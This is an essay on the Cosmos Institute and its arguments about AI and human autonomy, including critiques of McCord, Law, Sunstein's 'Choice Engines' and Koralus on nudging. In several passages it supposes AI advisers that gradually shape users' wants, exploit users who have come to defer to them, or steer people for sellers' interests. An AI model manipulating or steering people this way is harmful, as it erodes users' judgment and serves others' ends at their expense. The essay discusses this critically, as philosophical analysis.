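# The Cosmos Institute on AI, human autonomy and flourishing

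## The Cosmos Institute and its three principles

The Cosmos Institute is a nonprofit based in Austin, Texas, with a research home at the University of Oxford. It studies how artificial intelligence affects people's ability to think for themselves and direct their own lives, and it funds people who build AI that could strengthen that ability. Brendan McCord, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in 2024 and chairs it. Its writers disagree on some points, but they share the worry that an AI system can give accurate and helpful answers and still leave its users worse at deciding how to live.

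The worry bears on a choice that every designer of an AI assistant makes, knowingly or not. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one in another city. If the designer built it to give people what they say they want, the assistant gives a quick verdict. If the designer built it to promote what is good for them, it favours the option that tends to leave people in that position healthier or better off. If the designer cared most about the person's own capacity to decide, it helps them work out what matters to them without giving a verdict. The institute's writers want this third kind of AI.

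Four terms recur in their arguments. Flourishing means living well as a human being over a whole life, an idea that goes back to Aristotle's *eudaimonia*. On this view, a person can be perfectly content without flourishing. Paternalism means steering people towards what someone else judges to be good for them. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that alters behaviour without removing any of them, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen and cake round the corner. Engagement optimization means designing a system to maximize the time and attention people give it, whether or not they are glad of it afterwards.

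### Between a pause and acceleration

McCord came to philosophy late. After MIT he served as a submarine officer, and Joe Lonsdale, in *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?*, credits him with writing the US Defense Department's first AI strategy. He then founded two AI startups and sold them for $400 million, around the time his second child was born. In his founding essay for the Cosmos Institute, *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism* (2024), McCord recalls that he had been too busy solving puzzles to ask what ends they served. He began reading philosophy for three or four hours a night, once the children were in bed. The institute launched publicly in September 2024. *The Cosmos Institute, whose founding fellows include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark* (Wiggers, 2024) reported its first grants and its plan for an AI lab that month.

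The founding essay presents the institute as an alternative to two views that McCord thought dominated the debate about AI. One, which he calls existential pessimism, is the belief that advanced AI may kill everyone, so humanity should pause its development. He traces it to three overlapping movements: rationalism, longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) and effective altruism (which tries to do the most good per dollar or hour). He mainly objects that if extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it is an infinite expected loss, which outweighs every other human concern. He also fears that a world authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI could stop much else.

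The complaint about arithmetic applies to only some of the people it is aimed at. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe put its probability well above tiny and treat the loss as enormous but finite, so their calculations leave room for other concerns. The launch post's case against a pause is not very strong either. The Cosmos Institute asks readers to imagine that humanity had paused before Darwin or Einstein, but they published theories, while advocates of a pause want to stop companies from building particular machines.

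The other view is accelerationism, which holds that technology should advance as fast as possible. McCord finds two incompatible ideas of AI within it. Some accelerationists see AI as a tool, but someone must decide what a tool is for, which raises the old questions about the good life again. Others see AI as the next stage of a cosmic process that produces ever more complex life. On this view, humans are a stepping stone and their purposes hardly matter. McCord argues that in either case, advancing faster cannot be the only goal.

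McCord's position is closer to that of the accelerationists. He shares their optimism and their faith in markets and science, and disagrees only with the idea that progress is an end in itself. He worries mostly about undramatic risks, such as people losing their freedom, their purpose, or the expectation that they can be excellent at anything. The institute's name reflects the same politics. Ancient Greek used *taxis* for order that someone designs from above and *kosmos* for order that grows from below, and McCord prefers the second.

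### Reason, decentralization and autonomy

The institute bases its programme on three principles and pairs each with a thinker. It called the first principle "reason" at its launch, but had renamed it "truth-seeking" by May 2025, when it announced a joint grant programme with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organization (FIRE, 2025).

The truth-seeking principle draws on John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that silencing an opinion does harm whether it is right, partly right or wrong. If it is right, people lose the truth, and if it is partly right, they lose the part they were missing. If it is wrong, they lose the argument that would have reminded them why they believe the opposite, and their belief becomes a habit. The last case matters most for AI, because a chatbot that gives everybody the same confident answer removes the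 contest of opinions even when the answer is correct. The Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants are back!* (2026), a call for proposals, justifies its truth-seeking grants on the grounds that a decline in open disagreement weakens the process that catches errors.

The principle of decentralization comes from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy in the 1830s, who thought that a free society depends on the associations its citizens form for themselves. AI could make such groups easier to start and run. According to the launch post, it could also do the reverse if control over AI gathered in a few companies and governments, or if people withdrew into private worlds that AI arranges around them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls the second outcome a "hall-of-mirrors culture".

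The third principle, human autonomy, means self-rule: a person uses their own judgment to set the standards by which they choose. The institute draws on Aristotle's account of the self-mastery and deliberation that a person must develop through practice. Both outside control and convenience can threaten autonomy. The launch post counts some rules made in the name of AI safety or fairness as outside control. Convenience tempts people to stop doing the hard work of deciding.

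McCord uses the phrase "autocomplete for life" for where convenience leads. Autocomplete finishes a sentence as someone types it, and the user only has to accept. The launch post used the phrase under the first principle to describe people who take easy answers and give up looking for the truth. A year later McCord was also using it for decisions. In a podcast interview, McCord and Green's *From Philosophy to Code* (2025), he says people start with harmless questions, go on to ask what their own feelings mean or how to answer a friend, and end by simply asking what to do. He does not much mind being a bad navigator, because software finds the way for him, but he would mind losing the ability to deliberate about his aims, which he thinks is central to what makes a person human.

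His evidence in the interview is thin. He cites the "Claude boys", teenagers who claimed to live by whatever Anthropic's chatbot Claude told them. He grants that this began as a joke but says some people took it up in earnest. He also says that AI mediates a fifth of people's waking lives, and repeats the figure in the FIRE announcement, but gives no source in either place. These claims show why someone might worry, but they don't measure how many people hand over important decisions to AI.

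In 2026, a reader put a more basic objection to McCord, asking what made the three principles more than a well-packaged preference when China's approach to AI is also explicit and philosophical. McCord replied in the Cosmos Institute's *Can old ideas survive the AI age* that the principles are conditions for holding any moral view. A moral code binds people only if they can endorse it, McCord argued, and endorsing it requires autonomy. Even utilitarians, who would subordinate individual judgment to total welfare, use their own judgment when they become utilitarians. Truth-seeking matters because any view worth holding has to stay open to refutation. Decentralization gives people room to try things, fail and leave, which matters because no person or committee is wise enough to decide what is good for everyone.

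McCord admits hard cases, such as the Ash'ari school of Islamic theology, which holds that God's command makes an act right and that human reason does not discover its rightness independently. He also describes his view that closed systems are brittle as a bet, not a proof. The argument works well against anyone who would give people no say over their values, but it gives AI designers much less guidance. People may need some capacity for reflection before they can hold values, but it does not follow that they must keep using it on every question, or that they may not delegate many decisions once they have it.

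### From philosophy to code

The launch post argues that AI needs a "philosophy-to-code" pipeline to turn the principles into software, much as America's founders turned abstract ideas about liberty into law. The main place for this work is the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) at Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, the lab is part of the Institute for Ethics in AI, within the philosophy faculty, and the Cosmos Institute provided its founding support. Philipp Koralus, a philosopher who studies human reasoning, directs the lab as the first McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI. One early fellow, who had led a research team at OpenAI, worked there on how machines could help people cultivate virtue, a question that McCord thinks few companies could justify paying for. Koralus's own project is AI that makes people better at asking questions.

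The pipeline also needs what the institute calls philosopher-builders, technologists who design from an examined view of the human good. The Cosmos Institute's *The Philosopher-Builder* (2025) starts from the claim that technical choices already contain moral ones. Developers commonly train chatbots on scores that record which of two answers people preferred. A developer who maximizes those scores has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that what people want at the moment is good for them. The essay's model of a better builder is Benjamin Franklin, who started a subscription library because he believed knowledge should not belong to clergy and aristocrats, and trained and financed printers across the colonies because he believed dissent needed independent outlets.

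McCord's founding essay unintentionally raises a difficulty. He writes that philosophy may never get beyond a clear statement of its fundamental questions. Software cannot stop there, because an assistant has to respond, and any response favours some answer. The New Atlantis' *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* makes a related criticism, that the essay's view of philosophy is too thin for what McCord wants from it. The institute's best reply is probably to build tools that open up questions for users and settle as few as possible, though this still favours the view that people ought to ask them.

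### Programmes, money and company ties

The institute typically awards grants of $1,000 to $10,000, and recipients have 90 days to build a working prototype. The grants are modelled on Emergent Ventures, the grant programme of Tyler Cowen, an economist and one of the institute's founding fellows. The joint scheme with FIRE offered $1 million in cash and computing credits for truth-seeking projects, and a separate track covers autonomy. By 2026 the institute had supported more than 100 prototypes. The most recent round closed on July 26, 2026, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants*.

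One grantee built Priori, which identifies the unstated choices behind an AI answer, such as its tone or the values it assumes, and turns them into controls the user can adjust. Another trained a language model to predict the year a document was written, and used it to trace how word meanings change. The institute reports mostly conference papers, new companies and a prize as the results of its showcase projects. Those are respectable results for a few thousand dollars, but they do not show whether the tools make users more autonomous. Priori's builder and a fellow grantee have begun studying that question.

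Fellowships fund longer work for up to a year, typically at $75,000 a year, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Research & Fellowships*. The seminars combine the study of old books with current engineering. At Oxford, graduate students in computer science and philosophy read Mill on how societies correct their errors, then hear from the head of collective intelligence at Midjourney, an AI company. The Cosmos Institute's *Seminars & Events* lists Google DeepMind, Liberty Fund and St John's College among the institute's partners.

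Alongside the nonprofit, McCord's circle set up a company, Cosmos Holdings. In *Introducing Cosmos*, Johnathan Bi describes it as a for-profit firm that starts its own companies and invests in other founders who share the mission. The firm is betting that philosopher-builders will also make money, and the 2025 essay cites the success of the note-taking program Notion, the newsletter platform Substack and the Bloomberg terminal for financial traders as support. All three earn their money from their users. They show that a product can respect its users' judgment and prosper when those users pay, but not how it would fare against a free product funded by advertising.

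Many of the institute's associates work for the companies whose products it writes about. Clark is a founding fellow, and the Institute for Ethics in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic* records his Oxford talk on keeping one's mental autonomy as AI grows more powerful. Harry Law, one of the institute's regular essayists, was a senior researcher at Google DeepMind before he joined, according to Form Ventures' *Why "philosopher builders" are crucial in the AI era*.

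In June 2026 the ties grew closer. The Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group* named eight new senior research fellows, five of them from AI companies:

| Fellow | Employer |
|---|---|
| Séb Krier | Google DeepMind |
| Julia Haas | Google DeepMind |
| Houda Nait el Barj | OpenAI |
| Matthew Botvinick | Anthropic |
| Ben Bariach | Microsoft |
| Seth Lazar | Johns Hopkins University and the Australian National University |
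| Harvey Lederman | University of Texas at Austin |
| Andrew Hall | Stanford University |

They joined Koralus and Vincent Wang-Maścianica, also of the HAI Lab, who had held the fellowship since 2025. The institute wants its ideas to affect the technical choices that shape AI, and it now has fellows inside the companies that make those choices. This means it shares researchers with firms it may need to criticize. So far, it has still published essays about Anthropic's model, including two of the pieces it lists as its most popular, McCord's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* and Law's *The Last Temptation of Claude*.

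The stated mission has also widened since 2024. The launch post was mainly about putting philosophy into code. By November 2026, the Cosmos Institute described its task as backing people who build institutions that help us "author our own lives".

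## What autonomy means and why it is held to be part of a good life

Outside control and convenience threaten different parts of autonomy as the institute understands it. In his talk *Tool or Tyrant*, McCord describes autonomy as freedom of mind and freedom of action. Freedom of action means that nobody coerces you. Freedom of mind is a kind of self-mastery in which you think your aims through and can hold to them. A compulsive gambler, for example, has freedom of action but lacks freedom of mind.

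In the Cosmos Institute's *Autonomy or Empire* (October 2025), Harry Law writes that people get better with practice at thinking about how to live, revising their views when experience contradicts them, and acting on their conclusions. He thinks they need a community whose members credit one another with these same abilities. Kim, in *Reflections from Aspen Institute's Socrates Seminar*, adds a warning from Kant and Tocqueville that these abilities fade in people who let others think for them.

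The word "autonomy" can also mean several things. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, distinguish a capacity for self-government, the exercise of that capacity, success in governing oneself, and a right to do so. A retired judge who lets her son run her finances still has the capacity but isn't exercising it over her money. The institute's writers switch between capacity and exercise with little warning, and much of the dispute about AI depends on which one they mean.

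### Autonomy and agency

In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* (February 2026), McCord distinguishes agency, the capacity to get what you want, from autonomy, the capacity to determine what to want using your own judgment. He was arguing against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposal for "Choice Engines", AI systems that recommend options and correct for a person's biases. McCord thinks such a system could raise people's agency while lowering their autonomy.

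A real case comes from Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI*. Bi has a friend who asks ChatGPT where to eat, what to text women on dating apps and what to do each day. Bi calls him one of the smartest people he knows, and says the restaurants are better than the ones the friend finds for himself. The friend has gained agency, but he has handed over much of the choosing. McCord says little about the other combinations of agency and autonomy, but it isn't hard to think of examples:

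| | More autonomy | Less autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| More agency | A nurse works out that she would rather teach, retrains and finds a job at a school | Bi's friend gets good dinners and dates by doing what ChatGPT suggests |
| Less agency | A dissident in prison keeps to convictions she has examined but cannot act on them | A man wants whatever his social media feed advertises and can afford none of it |

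McCord's definition of autonomy has changed, as the example of the dissident shows. Under the definition in his Athens talk, she lacks half of autonomy because the state coerces her, but under his 2026 definition she has autonomy and lacks agency. The newer definition fits his worry about AI better, since nobody forces Bi's friend to consult ChatGPT.

The essayist Henrik Karlsson and his co-author Johanna Karlsson instead define agency as autonomy plus efficacy, so that a person with agency must already have independent goals. By that definition, Bi's friend has rather little agency. McCord accuses Silicon Valley's "you can just do stuff" crowd of having agency without autonomy, which is somewhat unfair to anyone who uses "agency" as the Karlssons do. His criticism does fit some of them. In Asterisk's *Can You Just Do Things?*, one speaker describes people who are "high agency" in the sense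 that they never bothered to learn social scripts, and someone like that may never have examined their own goals.

### The argument from formation

McCord's case that autonomy belongs to a good life draws on Mill and Aristotle. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People develop their judgment, and keep it, only by using it.
2. Developing and using judgment is part of flourishing and not only a means to it.
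3. People who take a ready-made answer from an AI do not use their judgment on that question.
4. So good outcomes that people receive ready-made leave out part of the good.

The claim about use comes from *On Liberty*, where Mill compares the mental and moral powers to muscles. McCord reads Mill as saying that choosing makes people better at choosing, not that people who choose for themselves make better decisions. Aristotle thought something similar about practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to act. He observed that a young person can be brilliant at geometry, but that practical wisdom takes years of experience of particular situations.

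This is plausible, though McCord's evidence is indirect. He cites early studies of students and programmers who worked with AI, but these measured skill at particular tasks, not judgment about how to live. The comparison with muscles supports only regular practice, since people can stay strong without carrying everything by hand. The Cosmos Institute's *AI vs. the Self-Directed Career* largely concedes this with its example of a physician who *sometimes* works through a diagnosis without AI. McCord says that buying one car on a machine's advice has a trivial effect, and that the harm comes from a decade of doing the same with every significant choice. Some choices also teach very little, because a person may pick a pension, for example, only once and learn thirty years later whether it was a good idea.

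The case for autonomy depends mostly on the claim about flourishing. McCord defends that claim in the Cosmos Institute's *You Are Not a Function* (April 2026) by drawing on Wilhelm von Humboldt, the diplomat who designed the University of Berlin after Napoleon defeated Prussia. The country wanted officers and administrators, but Humboldt offered it *Bildung*, the free development of all a person's powers through contact with things that resist them. Mill adopted the ideal, and Bill Glod, who writes in defence of individual liberty, says it underlies Mill's whole case for individuality. McCord compares a person to a tree, which can be made into good lumber but does not grow for that purpose.

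That is more a picture than an argument, and it won't persuade anyone who thinks only pleasant experience matters. A slightly stronger case comes from a thought experiment in which two women have equally good jobs, marriages and health. One worked out what she wanted, making several mistakes on the way, and the other followed instructions that happened to suit her. Many people would rather be the first woman, which is some reason to think self-direction matters for its own sake. But far fewer would choose her life if her mistakes had left her lonely and ill. Self-direction seems to be one part of a good life among others, and people can reasonably trade some of it away.

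The weakest claim in McCord's argument is that people who accept a ready-made answer don't use their judgment. Deciding whom to trust takes judgment, and is often hard. Someone who lets an AI choose her insurance may also use the evening she saved to think about whether to have another child. McCord's argument applies best to people who hand over the large questions too, or who never check whether the system still deserves their trust.

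### The case for deferring to AI

In the Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* (August 2025), McCord argues against the opposing view, that people should defer to AI. By deference he means letting an AI's judgment replace one's own, as opposed to using the AI as a tool. The idea comes from what forecasters call the outside view, which is to trust the record of similar cases over one's own hunch. McCord accepts that this works for engineers and insurers but objects to extending it to morality. Adam Smith, Kant and John Rawls also asked people to take an impartial standpoint, but each person had to imagine it and reason from it, whereas an AI would give them a finished verdict.

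McCord gives the defender of deference four arguments, all based on human weakness. One is that people neglect scale. A single identifiable victim moves them more than thousands of strangers do, and they discount the future. An AI that counted everyone, including the trillions who may live later, could correct this. McCord replies that people are ends in themselves whose loyalties and projects make them who they are, and that no one should treat a life as a quantity to maximize. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a mother to weigh her child as one among trillions, but it is a weak objection to more modest advice. The strangers are ends in themselves too, and a donor can take an AI's advice about which charity saves the most lives per dollar without betraying any loyalty.

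McCord adds that some goods, such as family love and courage in war, cannot be measured on a common scale. That is a reason to distrust any single score that combines them. But he also says that gains elsewhere can never compensate for lost autonomy, which is a much stronger claim than he needs. A patient who lets a surgeon make the decisions in an emergency is right to give up a little autonomy to save her life.

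The defender can also say that people are morally confused. Human intuitions evolved in small groups, and the philosopher Will MacAskill has argued that people today should assume they know almost nothing about what the best achievable future would be. Perhaps a more capable system could work it out. McCord replies that anyone that uncertain about the good cannot be confident that maximizing expected value is the right rule to give the machine. This is his best reply, at least against an AI with a moral theory built in. It would not apply to an AI that helped people inquire without assuming a theory, but such an AI is close to what the institute wants.

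McCord has less to say about coordination. Climate change and pandemics call for joint action, and an AI could act as the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who ends disorder by ruling everyone. McCord answers that a society where everyone follows one decision rule becomes fragile, because people stop trying things and finding out what fails. That should worry even someone who cares only about results, but his answer doesn't help anyone stop a pandemic. His 2026 replies to readers of the Cosmos Institute are better. He grants there that individual lives depend on a stable social order, and insists that people must be able to take part in judging its terms. A carbon tax that voters can debate and repeal coordinates millions of people without replacing their judgment.

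The last argument is that people fail to satisfy even their own preferences, for instance by eating and drinking too much. If an AI made them healthier and they said they were happier, the argument goes, they would have little reason to insist on choosing for themselves. McCord first replies that an AI may shape people's wants while supposedly satisfying them, so their reported satisfaction proves little. He is right about satisfaction, but doctors can measure health without asking anyone how they feel. He also says that the freedom to choose badly is part of what makes choice meaningful, and that adolescents grow up by making mistakes. This is true of a teenager who wastes a summer, but it is less convincing for a smoker who dies at fifty, because he has no chance to use what he learned.

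The philosopher Sarah Conly presses this point in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people often choose bad means to their own ends, and that governments should sometimes forbid those means, for example by banning cigarettes. McCord can't object that she imposes goals people don't share, because most smokers want a long life. The argument from formation doesn't help him much either, since a person who cannot buy cigarettes can still practise judgment on many other decisions. That argument is much stronger against a general adviser, which can take part in all of them. If exercising judgment is what matters, an assistant that coerces nobody can do more damage than a ban. This is awkward for the institute because it is so wary of state control.

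### Weakness of will

While McCord's opponents defer to AI on principle, Law's *The Last Temptation of Claude* (Cosmos Institute, February 2026) discusses people who do so against their principles, which is a form of *akrasia*, the Greek word for weakness of will. Law begins with a Stanford experiment in which children could eat one marshmallow at once or wait fifteen minutes for two. Those who waited seemed to do better in later life, but a larger 2018 study that controlled for factors such as household income found only a mild correlation. Law concludes that people may be able to cultivate self-control. The 2018 result is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it. It mainly weakens the idea that a child's willpower at four determines the rest of her life.

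According to Law, a person shows akrasia when she believes that another option is better, notices at the time or soon afterwards that she has fallen short, and feels some struggle. Law distinguishes two forms. In the clear-eyed form, a smoker lights a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't. In the "means-end" form, she tells herself that one won't hurt, to avoid seeing it as a lapse.

Law thinks AI tempts people in the means-end way. They tell themselves that the core ideas are theirs, or that they will review the draft anyway. He thinks AI is a special case because people who give in to it give up deliberation, which they would need to see through the excuse. Even those who do review the draft are evaluating when they might have been generating, so they never meet the alternatives they would have found while searching for the right words. They are also always tempted to do less, since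 a person who rewrites is tempted to revise instead, and a person who edits is tempted to skim.

Many people who write with AI will recognize themselves in this, but it fits poorly with Law's conditions. If the excuse works completely, the person never notices that she has fallen short, so by his definition she isn't weak-willed. Harwood, in *For An Amoral, Dispositional Account of Weakness of Will*, argues that weakness of will need not involve acting against one's better judgment and can be a mere disposition. That may describe Law's habitual user better. Someone who has decided on reflection that routine emails don't deserve her time has no standard to violate.

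Law also values the struggle itself. He cites Aristotle and the Christian monks of the fourth-century Egyptian desert, who called themselves "athletes of God" because they trained the will by resisting temptation. Aristotle's support is uncertain, because he ranked the temperate person, who no longer wants the wrong thing, above the self-controlled person, who wants it and resists. On his view, people struggle while they are training their character and mostly stop once it is good. This also counts against McCord, who writes as if a life without friction would hardly be human. Flourishing may require people to exercise judgment, but it doesn't follow that exercising it must be painful.

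### Whether every moral commitment needs autonomy

All of this assumes that autonomy is a basic value, which many people doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* says that treating it as one is very much a modern development, even in the Western tradition. McCord finds self-mastery in Aristotle, but not the idea that morality and politics should rest on individual self-government.

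Some of the doubts come from people connected to the institute or from thinkers it admires. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli, who collaborates with the institute, rejects the "fantasy" that humans are absolutely self-sovereign. The political scientist Ballingall reads Tocqueville, one of the institute's heroes, as believing that the freedom to direct one's life destroys itself unless people also look to others for leadership and counsel. A reader of the Cosmos Institute saw some irony in invoking autonomy to tell people how they ought to live. These doubts don't defeat the case for autonomy, because McCord never says that people invent their values from nothing, and recommending reflection is different from imposing it. But Ballingall's reading of Tocqueville does suggest that good judgment includes knowing whom to follow.

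McCord's main argument is that a moral code binds people only if they can endorse it. He anticipates the objection that this makes autonomy only a means to other goods. He calls that position unstable, because those goods become moral goods for a person only if she can take them on as her own.

If a code bound only those who actually endorsed it, a murderer could escape the rule against murder by rejecting it. McCord avoids this problem by requiring only that people be able to endorse the code. In Rubel and colleagues' terms, he has therefore defended a capacity but not its lifelong exercise.

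The gap is wider for the Ash'ari theologians, who hold that God's command makes an act right. McCord answers that a person who freely chooses submission does something categorically different from a person who never had the choice. That may be true, but an Ash'ari theologian can agree and still hold that the command binds both people.

The answer also permits more deference than McCord would like. Suppose a woman enters a convent and vows obedience after years of thought, and a man compares his record of decisions with an AI's and resolves to follow the AI from then on. If her submission is autonomous, it is hard to see why his is not. To object to the man's choice, McCord has to add that people must remain able to reconsider what they have endorsed. That is reasonable, and it brings back Mill's argument, because people who never practise judgment will be bad at reconsidering anything. Together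 the two arguments support requiring more than a single act of consent, but less than self-direction on every question. People need enough practice at judgment to notice when an arrangement has gone wrong, and a real way out of it.

### Aristotle and the liberals

Someone could meet that standard and still spend her life on trivia. Aristotle thought that some lives are objectively better than others and that the law should steer citizens towards them. Liberals mostly leave the choice of ends to the individual. In his Athens talk, McCord keeps something of each view and uses it to correct the other. He takes from Aristotle the warning that freedom may decay into passively satisfying wants that algorithms planted, and from liberalism the point that markets gave people modern medicine, books and leisure without any official ranking of purposes.

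McCord clearly believes that some lives are higher than others, and in his replies to readers he complains that modern education teaches the young the opposite. Yet he argues for decentralization on the grounds that nobody is wise enough to decide what is good for everyone. The two beliefs are compatible, since some lives can be better than others even if nobody has the knowledge or the right to impose them, but they leave the designer of an AI assistant with a problem. Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Glod thinks such a person is probably not living well by his own standards, which allows a liberal to criticize him without appealing to anyone else's. Aristotle would call it a poor life whatever the man's standards were. If the man has thought it over and asks an assistant to help him count, McCord's definition of autonomy doesn't settle whether the assistant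 should simply help or first ask him if this is worth his time.

Some philosophers try to remove the problem by building the good into their definition of autonomy. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, centres it on responsiveness to genuine reasons and values. The book *Ethical Autonomy* criticizes ordinary personal autonomy as too open and proposes a kind that combines self-rule with moral character. On these views, the grass-counter may not be fully autonomous. The danger is that an AI better at spotting genuine reasons could tell people who disagreed with it that they weren't really governing themselves. McCord similarly objects that Choice Engines end up defining what a person "really" wants.

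Joseph Raz offers a more promising combination in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things, but that there are many worthwhile lives and nobody can lead them all. This gives people plenty to choose between, even though not every choice is equally good. His view would suit the institute well, but he ties the value of autonomy to societies like the modern West, where people have to choose their own work, homes and spouses to do well, whereas McCord treats autonomy as a condition of moral commitment anywhere.

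Raz also leaves more room for deference than McCord does. In his account of authority, people do well to follow someone else's directives when doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have more successfully than they would by using their own judgment. The exception is any matter where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. By that test, a diabetic can let a machine set her insulin dose but shouldn't let it choose her husband, even if it would choose better.

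## The case against AI that steers people for their benefit or their attention

Cass Sunstein, whose proposal McCord attacks, thinks that many everyday decisions are more like setting an insulin dose than choosing a husband. People buy cars, pensions and insurance without knowing enough or thinking enough about the future, and a machine could often help them do better. McCord and Koralus think such help can threaten autonomy even when the advice is good and people are free to ignore it. They have a separate objection to systems that try to hold people's attention.

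### Sunstein's Choice Engines

*Brave New World?* (Sunstein 2024) counts even very simple tools as Choice Engines, such as one that asks for a price and a weight and suggests three laptops. Sunstein is most interested in engines that also correct for bias, especially present bias, the tendency to undervalue future costs and benefits. He cites a study in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents. An engine could tell such a buyer that one car costs $800 more than another but saves $8,000 over ten years. It could label that car "Best For You" and still show her the others.

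Sunstein wants AI to do this because existing government nudges often miss the people they are meant to help. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on people without it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same problem, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. A nudge can therefore improve the average choice and still make many people worse off. A personalized engine could leave careful eaters alone and help those who struggle.

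The realistic alternative to a Choice Engine may also be a mandate. When the Obama administration set fuel-economy standards, it projected $633 billion in benefits, including $529 billion in savings for consumers. Most of the case for the rule was that buyers were making mistakes, but the rule limited what carmakers could sell to everyone. A Choice Engine could help the buyers who overlook fuel costs and let the others buy what they like. McCord does not address this argument, which is a strong one for anyone who cares about liberty.

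In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) connects the proposal to Mill and Hayek, who defended free choice partly because people know their own situations best. He argues that an engine could preserve people's autonomy and respect their dignity if it filled the gaps in that knowledge and left them free to refuse. But he expects some engines to have their own biases and others to serve whoever sells the product. He says illiberal AI is already in place, and he wants legal safeguards.

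Some Choice Engines would restrict people's options more than others. Sunstein describes moderately paternalistic ones that make people click through several warnings, and highly paternalistic ones that forbid some choices altogether. He favors freedom of choice by default, but thinks strong evidence of harm can override it. His claim about autonomy is most plausible for the mild engines, and McCord responds to those.

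### Who decides what a person really wants

*Brave New Nudge*, McCord's reply for the Cosmos Institute, grants that Choice Engines may work and argues that they are dangerous for that reason. If people should choose for themselves only because they know best, the case for free choice weakens once a machine knows better. McCord answers with Mill's argument that people develop by making their own choices, and also draws on Hayek. Hayek thought markets gather knowledge that no planner could collect, and McCord stresses that much of this knowledge does not exist until people act, bear the consequences and adjust. For example, a woman may come to dislike a low driving seat only after trying four cars, so a Choice Engine would have no such preference to find before then.

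She would still learn something from driving the car the engine recommended, so this argument shows only that she loses what she would have learned by comparing cars. The argument is stronger when applied to a whole society, because an engine that predicts what people like from their past choices needs some people to keep choosing without it. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Liberalism*, finds a similar tension between his behavioural economics and his respect for Hayek.

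McCord's sharper objection is that, in practice, a Choice Engine will decide what counts as a bias. It steers people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias, so something has to separate biases from preferences. Suppose the woman wants a sporty car that burns a lot of fuel. She is making a mistake by her own standards if she forgot about the fuel, but she has a preference if she knows the cost and driving is the best part of her week. Her shopping history may look the same in both cases.

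Sunstein's partial answer is that users could say what they care about and compare rankings that use different criteria. That would return much of the decision to them. But he also suggests that an engine might choose how much detail to show a user by predicting what she would want if she were informed and unbiased. That raises the same problem again, because the engine would be deciding for her how much she sees.

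### From one car to ten years

McCord uses the term "constitutional drift" for an adviser gradually coming to set a person's priorities. After the first purchase, the woman has a car that is cheaper to run and has lost almost nothing. She then asks the engine about insurance, a mortgage and a job with a longer commute. Deferring is reasonable each time because its record is better than hers, but it leaves her with less practice at deciding. The engine also comes to infer what she wants from past choices that it recommended. After ten years, it recommends what she wants, but its recommendations have shaped those wants. She can still opt out but has little basis for doing so. By Sunstein's measures, she is doing as well as a woman who made equally good decisions herself.

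This could happen, but only if the engine advises her on most of her life and she rarely disagrees with it. She will also still have to deal with her children and her boss. Husbands, advertisers and friends have always shaped what people want, but a single adviser involved in every decision, working to a standard she never sees, would be new.

McCord expects two further harms. First, people who already deliberate well will use the engines as tools, while others will let the engines decide for them, so the capacity for self-rule may become more unequal. Second, someone who has deferred to a good engine for years will struggle to notice when its owner starts to exploit her. Sunstein also worries about manipulative engines but relies mainly on regulators to stop them. If McCord is right, those regulators would get fewer complaints from users when they most needed them.

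McCord sees this future described in the last pages of Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*. Tocqueville imagined a mild power that looks after people's pleasures and watches over their fate without breaking anyone's will. McCord quotes his line that "it does not destroy, it prevents things from being born." Unlike a parent, this power tries to keep people in childhood rather than prepare them for adulthood.

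The comparison is a little unfair to Sunstein, because Tocqueville was describing one central power over a whole nation, whereas a user could switch between competing engines. But Sunstein writes of engines "authorized or required by law", and the comparison becomes fairer as the law requires more of them.

### Koralus on nudging

In an older defence against critics of this kind, *Nudging and Choice Architecture Ethical Considerations*, Sunstein called it pointless to object to nudging as such, because governments, businesses, customs and even the weather all nudge. For example, an employer's pension form can enrol workers unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or stop them from continuing until they answer. The first two options favour one outcome, and the third forces people to deal with a question they might prefer to skip.

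Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, agrees that people cannot consider every choice and that some defaults have to remain, but he denies that this makes deliberate steering inevitable. Many old cities, for example, have layouts that nobody planned. A liberal government also has to distinguish between acting and leaving things alone, because there is much that it may not interfere with. Wording does not sway every choice either. Some framing effects shrink as people gain experience, and a 2022 analysis that Koralus cites found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

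That last finding also helps Sunstein, because nudges that barely work pose little threat to autonomy. Koralus has to assume that AI will make nudges more powerful. Sunstein is also right about the pension form, since an employer who knows that most people keep the default is steering them whichever default he picks. But that does not justify steering in the many places where nobody has to set a default.

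Koralus's objection to personalized nudges is more original. Everyone who buys soda sees the same warning label, so people can argue about it and vote for politicians who will remove it. If an AI shows the warning to you but not to your neighbour, the two of you have no shared experience to argue about. At the extreme, people would know only that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", a notice Koralus thinks would be as useless as a cookie banner. Sunstein says officials owe the public transparency, so this is a serious problem by his own standard.

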